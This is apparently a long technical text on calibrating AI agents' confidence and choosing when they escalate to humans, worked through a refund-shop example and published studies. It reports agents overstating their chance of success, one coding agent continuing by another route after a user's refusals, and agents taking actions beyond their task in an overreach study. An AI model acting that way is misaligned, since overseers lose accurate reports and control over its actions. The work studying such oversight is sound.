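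A separate judge can check finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the first, judge patches from 100 software tasks. The judges predicted success rates of 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. For all three models, judges that saw only the task and the code, before any patch was written, were slightly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success, perhaps because a plausible patch reassures the judge. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

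Telling the judge to look for bugs lowered its confidence. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on passing and failing patches, so a simple numerical correction could have had the same effect. Claude's fell by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on passing ones, so the instruction may have added information about which patches were failing, though this difference is also uncertain.

The judge can also be a simple statistical model, such as the one Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* to score a whole run from features of the process. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues adapted this model to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it ranked the results less well than the agents' own stated percentages did.

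One method estimates the agent's chance of being right from its record. It finds 50 past cases that resemble the new one and where the agent stated similar confidence, and calculates the percentage that turned out right. It then shows the agent this record, asks for a revised percentage and averages the two numbers. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps where failed runs often show no obvious sign of failure, the method had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.83 for the agent's stated percentage alone. Setting aside the least confident tenth of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs raised the success rate of the rest from 80.5% to 89.2%.

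The grades in the record need to come from a source other than the agent. When the model graded its own past cases, the method did worse than with no grades, because the model marked as correct the cases it had been confidently wrong about. A separate judge that agreed with the true grades 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit.

For a refund agent on a closed commercial model, a stated percentage corrected by past outcomes is the most practical choice. But how well the estimate works depends at least as much on the task as on the method. In the same experiments, the AUROC of the stated percentage ranged from 0.58 on AppWorld to 0.94 on simulated science tasks, so an operator has to measure it on the agent's own work.

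### Measuring and repairing calibration

Suppose the refund agent states a confidence of 0.99 on the 600 easiest requests, 0.97 on the next 300 and 0.91 on the 100 hardest.

| Requests | Stated confidence | Share actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

A reliability diagram plots an agent's accuracy against its stated confidence. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it. Matsnev drew these diagrams for GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks, using three ways of asking for its confidence, and every curve lay below the diagonal.

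The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. For the refund agent it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.21, or 0.042. Even with this small average error, the agent never asks for help at a threshold of 0.90, and the shop pays $1,980 instead of $1,380. The extra $600 comes from the few requests whose stated confidence is on the wrong side of the threshold, but the ECE averages over all requests. Real confidence scores take many values, so the analyst must first group them into bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method looks best.

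The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The refund agent scores 0.060, and would score 0.055 if it stated its true chances of being right. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also penalises an agent that cannot tell easy cases from hard ones.

Three standard methods correct the confidence scores using cases with known answers. Two of them adjust the log-odds of a confidence c, defined as ln(c / (1 − c)).

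Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by the same constant, which pulls all scores towards 0.5. It works badly for this agent because a constant large enough to lower 0.91 to 0.70 would also lower 0.99 to 0.84, and the agent would then escalate everything. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. With a multiplier of 1.33 and an added term of −2.24, it correctly turns the agent's three scores into 0.98, 0.92 and 0.70. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the score rises, so here it would copy the third column of the table. Because it is so flexible, it is more likely to fit noise when there is little data. Even if the agent answers 70 of 100 hard requests correctly, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

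### What a constant bias does

Suppose the agent's confidence is always too high by an amount b, so that it reports p + b. With a threshold t, it escalates when

p + b < t, which is the same as p < t − b

An agent that is overconfident by 0.05 treats a threshold of 0.90 as if it were 0.85. The refund shop loses nothing, because none of its three groups has a true chance between those values. If the true chances were spread evenly from 0.70 to 1.00, the agent would wrongly keep about 167 of the 1,000 requests, and the total cost would rise from $2,500 to $2,625. An agent that is underconfident by 0.05 acts as if the threshold were 0.95, which, with the shop's original three groups, raises the cost from $1,380 to $1,560.

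An operator who knows the bias can subtract it from every score or add it to the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition, so the threshold is more likely to need raising than lowering. But the size and even the direction of the bias can change with the task. GPT-5-mini was too pessimistic about loans and too optimistic about toxic comments, so it would need opposite corrections for the two.

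### A calibrated score can still be useless

The refund agent is right on 93.4% of all requests. If it states 0.93 every time, its ECE is only 0.004, ten times lower than for the agent in the table. But a constant estimate gives the shop no way to choose which requests to review. The agent escalates nothing at a threshold of 0.90 and everything at 0.95. If the shop reviewed 100 requests at random, it would catch about seven errors instead of 30, and the reviews would cost more than they saved. The Brier score is slightly worse for this agent (0.062) than for the overconfident one (0.060).

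Real agents' confidence scores can be well calibrated yet barely separate successes from failures. In one of Mammen and colleagues' Python tests, the token-probability score had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, while predicting the model's average success rate of 35.6% for every task would have scored 0.229. The better probe had a far worse ECE, 0.040, but an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.179. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to cut the GPT judge's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Platt scaling does not change the order of the scores, so the judge's AUROC stayed at 0.58, and most of the corrected scores must lie close to the average success rate.

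Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the operator uses the score. A shop with time for exactly 60 reviews can send the reviewer the 60 requests with the lowest confidence scores, so only the ranking matters. The overconfident agent in the table would do this as well as a perfectly calibrated one. A threshold derived from costs also requires calibrated scores, at least near the threshold. If the ranking is good, recalibrating the scores is easy, but if it is poor, the operator needs a different source of confidence scores.

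### When costs in the prompt change the estimate

An operator might state in the prompt how bad an error would be and let the model decide when to ask for help. This information should change only the model's threshold for asking, because the severity of an error doesn't affect the chance that an answer is wrong. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust the threshold without also changing their estimate of that chance.

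They collected 720 AI-written patches for 360 issues in Python software projects. For each issue, one patch had passed a set of tests and one had failed. Four AI models reviewed the patches: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5, and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool. They gave 15,792 responses across all conditions. In the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 patches under two prompts, giving a probability of failure and a decision each time. One prompt treated both kinds of error as equally bad. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and included the resulting rule to reject any patch with a failure probability of 1/11 (0.091) or more. That rule sets a confidence threshold of about 0.909, which differs slightly from the shop's 0.90 because rejecting a bad patch carries no penalty here.

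When only the policy in the prompt changed, the reported failure probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. These figures count increases and decreases alike. In a smaller controlled test, three reviewers reported a lower average risk under the stricter policy, and Grok's average hardly moved. Part of the change is noise. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt on 40 cases, the answers moved by 4.6 to 15.4 points. The new policy added 2.0 to 6.8 points to that, and for DeepSeek the addition could be chance. Mistral's answers show one way the policy affects the estimate. In the controlled test, each prompt included a card marking the patch as either clear or suspect, with a stated reliability. In 37 of the 80 cases with a clear card, Mistral gave exactly the printed threshold as its probability of failure, and it never did so in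 the matching cases without that threshold.

To measure how much harm this did, the researchers applied the 0.091 rule in code to both sets of probabilities, which differed only in the prompt used to produce them. The table gives the average loss per issue, counting 10 for accepting the bad patch and 1 for rejecting the good one. Rejecting every patch would give an average loss of 1.00.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions, 10:1 prompt | Rule in code, probabilities from 10:1 prompt | Rule in code, probabilities from equal-cost prompt |
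|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

The losses in the first two columns are similar, so most of the harm came from the probabilities and little from reviewers misapplying the rule. The last column is much better, but mainly because the rule then accepted at most 2.25% of patches. No reviewer did better than rejecting every patch.

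Kudum and colleagues then built a modular version. The reviewer gives only a probability of failure and isn't given the costs. A separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, produces a risk score. Code combines the two with a formula fitted on other projects and applies the threshold. This system accepted 58% to 68% of patches at equal costs, with a loss of 0.69 to 0.85, and accepted none at a cost ratio of 10:1.

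Keeping costs out of the prompt stops them from distorting the estimate, but the estimate can still be weak. The combined scores had Brier scores of 0.220 to 0.234, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. An agent that escalated instead of rejecting would have sent every patch to a person. Half of the patches in the test were bad by design, so a project with a lower failure rate might be able to accept some. The experiment also changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so it does not show which of them affected the answers. Either way, it supports Elkan's advice to keep the two stages separate.

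### From one step to a whole task

A refund is one decision, but a coding or research agent may take dozens of steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and each has an independent 0.98 chance of being right. The chance that the whole task succeeds is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. An agent that asks for help only when a step's chance of being right is below 0.90 will never ask, and about one task in three will fail.

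Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time, for a product of 0.25. The task would succeed half the time if one coin toss decided both steps, and never if the second step succeeded only when the first failed. In the simulated household tasks they measured, steps tended to succeed together, so the product underestimated the chance of completing the task. The product also leaves out the fact that agents can repair a failed step.

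Products of step confidences can also look more informative than they are. On the same kind of household task, a score that Matsnev built from such products had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. The score mostly reflected the length of the run, and long runs usually failed.

Many routes can lead to a solution, so it is often unclear what a correct step would be. It makes more sense to estimate the outcome of the whole task directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the chance that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

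Such estimates are poor early in a run. Halfway through the web-research tasks, Li and colleagues' models stated an average confidence of 77%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded, and no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning the line of search that their early confidence refers to. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions constrain later ones, the AUROC halfway was 0.66 to 0.78. Kaddour and colleagues found only 0.51 to 0.64 at the same point on their software tasks, so coding agents' early estimates are not reliably better.

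For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. That works when the steps only read web pages. An agent about to pay a refund or delete a file cannot wait until the end of the run to check its confidence, and its estimate for the whole task may be nearly useless at that point. It can still estimate the chance that this payment or deletion is right and compare it with the threshold for that action.

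## What feedback on past escalations reveals and hides

To correct a confidence score or learn a threshold, an operator needs past cases where someone knows whether the agent was right. Most of this knowledge comes from people who approve the agent's requests, undo its actions or complain about them. The resulting record covers the cases the agent escalated far better than those it decided alone, and its accuracy depends on how closely people looked before they answered.

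### The signals

| Signal | What it suggests | When it arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the agent's proposal | Unneeded escalation | At once | People approve without reading |
| Refusal | Needed escalation | At once | It may rule out one step or the whole approach |
| Correction | Needed escalation, plus the right answer | At once | It may reflect taste and not an error |
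| "You need not have asked" | Unneeded escalation | At once | The person may just be busy |
| User interruption | Missed escalation | During the task | It happens only if someone is watching |
| Reversed action | Missed escalation | Minutes to weeks | People also change their minds |
| Complaint | Missed escalation | Days to weeks | Many people with a grievance never complain |
| Repeat contact | Missed escalation | Days to weeks | The customer may have a new problem |
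| Incident report | Missed escalation with serious harm | Weeks to months | Nobody files one for a small error |

Approvals are the most common signal and among the least reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline, so software should not treat them as a lasting preference.

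Refusals are rarer and carry more information, but their scope is often unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach respected the refusals. A "no" can mean "not this command" or "not this approach", and a simple log does not record which was meant.

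Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the user requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Developers who had stepped in over a misunderstanding were more likely to want the agent to ask when instructions are ambiguous (66%, compared with 40% of the others). That supports counting an interruption over a misunderstanding as a missed escalation. But the absence of an interruption is weak evidence that the agent was right not to ask, since only 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

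Complaints reveal some errors much better than others. Suppose half of the refund agent's 36 unreviewed errors are wrong refusals and half are wrong payments. If half of the wrongly refused customers complain and nobody returns an undeserved refund, the shop hears about nine errors, all of them refusals. An agent trained on these complaints would learn to pay more often.

Late signals also make recent decisions look better than old ones. If complaints take up to a month to arrive, last week's decisions will seem almost free of errors. The shop should count a decision as correct only after most complaints have had time to arrive.

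### Recording what the agent would have done

To know whether an escalation was needed, the shop must compare the right decision with the one the agent would have made alone. The reviewer supplies the right decision, but the agent has to record its own provisional answer before it hears back.

Suppose the agent escalates the 100 hardest refund requests, and the reviewer approves 60 and refuses 40. The shop then has 100 correct decisions, but it can't tell how many the agent would have got right unless the agent recorded a provisional answer to each request before escalating it. With those answers, the shop can see that, say, 70 match the reviewer's decisions.

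Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat this as a missing-data problem. They imagine a customer choosing between two image-recognition services. The free version of each declines some images, and the paid version answers everything. If a free version always declines a certain kind of image, the customer cannot learn how the paid version would do on it, because the hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad. The researchers can estimate the hidden performance only if the service has some chance of answering every kind of image. An operator who runs the agent can solve the problem more easily by storing the agent's provisional answer without acting on it.

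A reviewer who sees the agent's provisional answer may simply agree with it, and the escalation is then recorded as unneeded even if the answer was wrong. Hiding the answer until the reviewer has decided avoids this but takes more of the reviewer's time. When the agent asks a clarifying question, its provisional answer is the guess it would otherwise have acted on, such as that a customer who wrote "wrong size" wants an exchange. In a long task, the provisional answer covers only the next step, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed and repaired a mistake later.

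### One-sided feedback

When the agent acts alone, the shop knows what the agent decided but seldom finds out what the right decision was. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) defines a learning problem with the same gap, and *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) develops it further. A learner inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out only about the apples it tastes. Tasting corresponds to escalating, so tasting a rotten apple is an unneeded escalation and discarding a good one is a missed escalation.

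An agent that finds out about its errors only by asking can learn its weak spots by also asking about some cases that look safe. Suppose it faces T cases and would miss M escalations while learning its weak spots if it always found out about its errors. If it instead has to ask to find out, and asks about a random share r of the cases that look safe, this adds at most r × T unneeded escalations. Each weak spot then causes about 1/r errors before a check reveals it, so the agent misses about M/r escalations in all. The sum r × T + M/r is smallest when r = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(T × M).

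With 1,000 cases and 10 weak spots, the agent should check 10% of the cases that look safe, which leads to up to 100 unneeded and 100 missed escalations. With 100,000 cases, it needs to check only 1%. The maximum number of errors rises to 2,000, but that is 2% of cases instead of 20%. These rates weight both errors equally. If a missed escalation costs nine times as much as an unneeded one, as in the refund shop, the best rate of checking for the 1,000 cases is 30%.

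Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*, show how the two errors differ. In one of their examples, adapted to the shop, an agent always gets refunds wrong for one product out of an endless range. If it heard about every error, it would make only one mistake. If it hears only when it asks, the number of mistakes has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of requests. In the reverse case, the agent needs help with every product except one. It asks about everything, and the first reply about that product corrects it. An overly cautious agent therefore gets the feedback it needs to correct itself, but an overconfident agent doesn't because it never asks.

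The calculation above assumes that some rule sorts every case correctly, which isn't true of refunds. Raman and colleagues proved that learning is still possible with noisy labels, and that the number of extra mistakes grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of cases. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, found a widely applicable method that doesn't need random checks, but random checks let the shop estimate its error rate with very few assumptions.

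Statisticians call a related problem selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as evaluating a decision system with data that the system itself produced.

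*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data predicts outcomes only for the kind of people whom the human decision-makers selected. Likewise, a model that learns only from escalated refunds estimates the agent's accuracy on low-confidence requests, which is 70% in the shop, rather than its overall accuracy of 93.4%. The paper also warns that the usual statistical corrections fail if some cases have no chance of getting a label. This happens with a fixed threshold, because no request above 0.90 reaches a reviewer.

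*The Selective Labels Problem* partly addresses this gap by using differences between decision-makers. The shop could do the same by running half of its requests at a threshold of 0.90 and half at 0.95. It would then get labels for about 150 of the requests on which the agent is 92% reliable. Those reviews would cost $450 and prevent $360 of errors. The shop would still learn nothing about the 600 easiest requests.

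### How unnoticed errors lower the threshold

At a threshold of 0.90, the refund agent makes 36 errors on the 900 requests it decides alone. Suppose customers and staff notice a quarter of these errors, at the same rate for easy and hard requests. The record then contains three errors among the 600 easiest requests and six among the other 300. The agent appears to be 98% accurate on those 300, but its true accuracy is 92%. A program that used this record without correcting for unnoticed errors would calculate that the agent is underconfident by 0.06 and lower the threshold to 0.84.

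This can happen repeatedly. Each time the threshold is lowered, more cases go unreviewed, and three in four of the errors on those cases are never recorded. An unreviewed error costs the shop $30 but adds only $7.50 to the recorded cost on average. A program that minimised the recorded cost would therefore lower the threshold to 1 − 3/7.50, or 0.60.

At that threshold, the agent decides all 1,000 requests and makes 66 errors, of which the shop notices 16 or 17. The shop's recorded cost falls by $75, from $570 to $495, even though its true cost rises by $600, from $1,380 to $1,980.

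The one warning in the record is a jump in the agent's accuracy on the hardest requests, from 70% while reviewers saw them to an apparent 92.5% once reviews stopped. An improvement that begins the day reviews end is more likely to come from missing labels than from a better agent.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit supplies the missing feedback by checking a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone. If the shop audits 10% of the 900 unescalated requests, it pays $270 for 90 reviews. Reviewers find 3.6 errors on average. Each audited request represents ten, so the shop multiplies the number of errors found by ten, which gives an average estimate of 36. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many audits, however few customers complain.

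The weighting matters when the shop combines audits with escalations. The 100 escalated requests contain 30 wrong provisional answers, and the 90 audited ones contain 3.6 errors. Pooling them without weights gives an error rate of 18%. Counting each escalated case once and each audited case ten times gives 66 errors in 1,000 requests, which is the true rate of 6.6%. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, weights each case by one divided by its chance of being in the sample.

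A single audit is still imprecise. The estimate of 36 has a standard deviation of about 18, and one audit in 50 would find no errors. It is even harder to tell whether the 300 requests nearest the threshold belong above it. The shop would need to audit about 740 cases, or 25 batches at 30 per batch, to measure the agent's accuracy on these requests with a standard error of one percentage point.

The shop can learn more about errors near the threshold from the same 90 reviews by auditing 20% of the requests there and 5% of the easiest ones. Each error found near the threshold then counts as 5 errors in the estimate, and each one found among the easiest requests counts as 20. The estimate of total errors is as precise as before, but the standard deviation of the estimate for requests near the threshold falls from about 15 errors to 10.

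If reviewers audit a decision before the agent carries it out, they can prevent the errors they find, which saves $108 on average and lowers the audit's net cost to $162. Few users of coding agents have a similar process. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they log or audit what their agents do.

### An unneeded escalation need not be a mistake

With provisional answers and audits, the shop can count both kinds of error, but not every unneeded escalation is a failure. Even at the cheapest threshold, 70 of the agent's 100 escalations are unneeded, and for requests exactly at 0.90, 90% would be.

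Suppose a trainer deducts one point for each unneeded or missed escalation. An agent that is right with probability p then expects to lose p points by asking and 1 − p points by acting, so it should ask only when p is below 0.50. None of the shop's requests are that hard, so the agent would learn never to ask. If the trainer notices only a quarter of the missed escalations, the agent learns to ask only when p is below 0.20.

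Setting the penalties in proportion to the true losses, $3 and $27, brings the threshold back to 0.90. The shop can also group escalations by the agent's confidence and judge each group separately. The agent is asking too often in a group only if more than 90% of its escalations there prove unneeded. In the hardest group the share is 70%, well below that limit, so the agent isn't asking too often there.

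A user who says "you didn't need to ask" may only mean that the agent guessed right this time, as it usually does near the threshold. The user may also mean that the agent can take this kind of action without asking from now on. The agent can ask the user to confirm a narrow rule, for example that it may message this recipient without asking.

### How carefully people answer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is right whenever the agent asks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested how well people check a coding agent's requests. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real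 one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic offers in place of most permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than auto mode alone.

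Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The setting probably made people less careful than at work, because a wrong answer could not damage their own code. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default for most of its plans. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, so the comparison covers only the dangerous commands that were let through. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let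 11% of the dangerous commands through.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. But combined with the experiment, it suggests that an approval is only weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users refuse dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did. Then 0.89% of the commands they approve would still be dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to read plans more closely than single commands.

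People outside the software industry also often approve actions they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some of these approvals may have been sincere. For instance, most participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. The approval rate without that call is 32%. A third of the participants also let the agent read their private messages.

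Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action this way, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). The survey relies on self-reports and its sample does not represent developers in general, but the gap between reviewing code and reviewing actions appears within the same people.

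### Alert fatigue

Medicine has studied how people ignore warnings for much longer. Hospital software warns clinicians about drug interactions and allergies, and they can override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Depending on the study, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Whether a dismissed alert is good evidence that the warning was unneeded can therefore depend on the hospital.

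*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used records from 112 primary care clinicians to look for the cause of alert fatigue. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months. Too many reminders at once, especially repeated ones, seem to matter more than long exposure. However, the study compares different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways.

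Fewer alerts can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After redesigning the system and cutting alerts by 75%, the centre found that clinicians accepted it better. The redesign also made the alerts more selective, so the lower number may not fully explain the improvement.

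Reducing the number of requests may not help much on its own. In the simulated day with 18 actions, participants who received only 10 requests, because a model handled the rest, approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, a slightly higher share than those who received all 18. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to build up, but it also shows that people can approve carelessly without being tired.

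### When more requests make the labels worse

Inattentive reviewers make the agent look more accurate than it is. On the 100 hardest refunds, the agent's provisional answer is wrong 30 times. An attentive reviewer corrects all 30, so the record shows the agent's true accuracy of 70%. If a reviewer corrects only 15, the agent appears 85% accurate. If a reviewer corrects fewer than 10, it appears more than 90% accurate, and a program that learns from the record would stop escalating these requests.

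With reviewers like these, stopping would save money, because preventing fewer than ten errors does not cover the cost of 100 reviews. But the record makes it look as if the agent no longer needs help, when in fact the help has become useless. The shop could save $600 on these requests by restoring the reviewer's attention, but it won't think to do so if it believes the agent is right nine times in ten.

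An operator who responds to errors by asking for more reviews can increase both errors and costs. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 300 reviews and, with perfect reviewers, cuts the remaining errors from 36 to 12. But if the extra work makes reviewers miss half of the errors sent to them, 39 remain, and the total cost is $2,370 instead of $1,380. An operator who sees more errors may then raise the threshold again.

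Tired users may also turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. After that, the affected commands produce no approvals or refusals to learn from.

The shop can measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally planting requests with wrong proposals and known answers, much as the Anthropic experiment did. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors and correct 15 of the agent's real proposals, the true number of wrong proposals is probably nearer 30. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Audits need the same correction, because an auditor who misses half the errors would report 18 where there are 36.

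## Learning a threshold from logged outcomes

Once the shop stores the agent's provisional answers and audits some of the requests the agent decided alone, it can estimate how often the agent was right on both sides of the threshold. It can then set the threshold from this sample without having to trust the agent's stated confidence.

### Fitting a threshold to past cases

The simplest method starts with a calibration curve, which gives the agent's actual accuracy at each level of stated confidence. The shop then calculates what its requests would have cost in total at each threshold, weighting audited requests as before, and picks the one with the lowest total.

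The overconfident agent states 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91 when its true chances of being right are 0.98, 0.92 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.90 on the stated numbers, it never escalates, and the total cost is $1,980. With a threshold of 0.94, it escalates 100 times, and the total cost is $1,380, the lowest possible. The search finds this threshold even though the stated numbers are wrong, because only their order has to be right.

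The curve smooths out some of the chance variation that would affect a threshold chosen directly from the raw outcomes. The shop can also reuse the curve when costs change. If an error comes to cost $60, the shop only has to find the stated confidence at which the curve reaches 0.95.

Either version can choose a bad threshold from a small sample. Suppose the shop has checked 50 of the 300 requests on which the agent is 92% reliable. There is about a 20% chance that six or more of the 50 will be wrong, which would make the agent seem less than 90% reliable. The cheapest threshold for that sample would then escalate the whole group, even though this actually costs $180 more per 1,000 requests. The shop should also estimate the cost of its chosen threshold on fresh cases, because the best of many candidates usually looks cheap partly by luck.

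### Only the cases at the threshold matter

Let C(t) be the average cost per request when the threshold is t, f(t) the density of requests at that confidence, and a(t) the agent's actual accuracy on them. Raising the threshold slightly moves the requests at t from acting to asking. The shop starts paying for their reviews and stops paying for their errors, so the cost changes at the rate

C′(t) = f(t) × [escalation cost − error cost × (1 − a(t))]

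At the cheapest threshold this rate is zero, which means that

1 − a(t) = escalation cost / error cost

The shop's best threshold is the confidence level at which the agent is wrong on one in ten requests. This is Chow's rule with measured accuracy in place of the agent's own estimate. If accuracy rises with confidence, the agent's accuracy away from the threshold affects the shop's costs but not the best threshold. For example, the best threshold is the same whether the agent is right on 97% or 99.9% of the easiest requests. An audit meant for setting the threshold should therefore concentrate on requests near it.

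Adjusting the threshold until missed and unneeded escalations cost the same in total gives the wrong answer, because those totals include many cases that a small change in the threshold doesn't affect. Suppose the agent is calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly from 0.70 to 1.00. At the best threshold, 0.90, unneeded escalations cost $1,600 per 1,000 requests and missed ones cost $500. Balancing the two would lower the threshold to about 0.85 and raise the shop's total cost from $2,500 to $2,633.

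With the shop's original three groups, balancing the two costs leads instead to too many escalations. At a threshold of 0.90, missed escalations cost $1,080 and unneeded ones $210. To make the two totals equal, the agent must also escalate about 169 of the 300 requests in the middle group, which raises what the shop pays from $1,380 to $1,481.

### Adjusting the threshold one case at a time

The shop can also update the threshold after each checked request, which saves refitting a curve. It uses only requests whose confidence is close to the current threshold and applies the rule

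new threshold = old threshold + step × (error cost × wrong − escalation cost)

Here "wrong" is 1 if the agent's provisional answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. At the shop's costs, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 27 times the step, and a right answer lowers it by 3 times the step. The changes cancel out when nine answers are right for every wrong one. The rule is a form of stochastic gradient descent, which reduces a quantity in small steps, each based on one example.

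In the shop's three groups, the requests just above the threshold are wrong 8% of the time, so on average they lower it (30 × 0.08 − 3 = −0.6). Those just below are wrong 30% of the time, so on average they raise it (30 × 0.30 − 3 = 6). The threshold settles between these two groups, where every position leads to the same decisions. If confidence is spread evenly instead of in groups, the threshold settles around 0.90. If the agent then overstates its confidence by 0.05, the threshold adjusts without anyone measuring the bias. It settles around a stated confidence of 0.95, where the true chance of being right is still 0.90.

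The rule works only if the shop limits it to requests near the threshold. If the shop applied the rule to every escalated request, it would compare the average error rate of all escalations with one in ten. With evenly spread confidence, that average is still 15% when the agent escalates everything, so the threshold would rise until the agent always asked.

The step size trades speed against stability. The table gives approximate figures for the evenly spread requests.

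| Step | Rise after a wrong answer | Fall after a right answer | Checked cases to halve the distance from 0.90 | Typical wobble around 0.90 | Extra cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 23 | 0.037 | $69 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 | 77 | 0.020 | $20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 0.0003 | 231 | 0.012 | $7 |

A sensible plan is to start with a large step and reduce it, but not to zero, so that the threshold can still adjust when the agent or its cases change.

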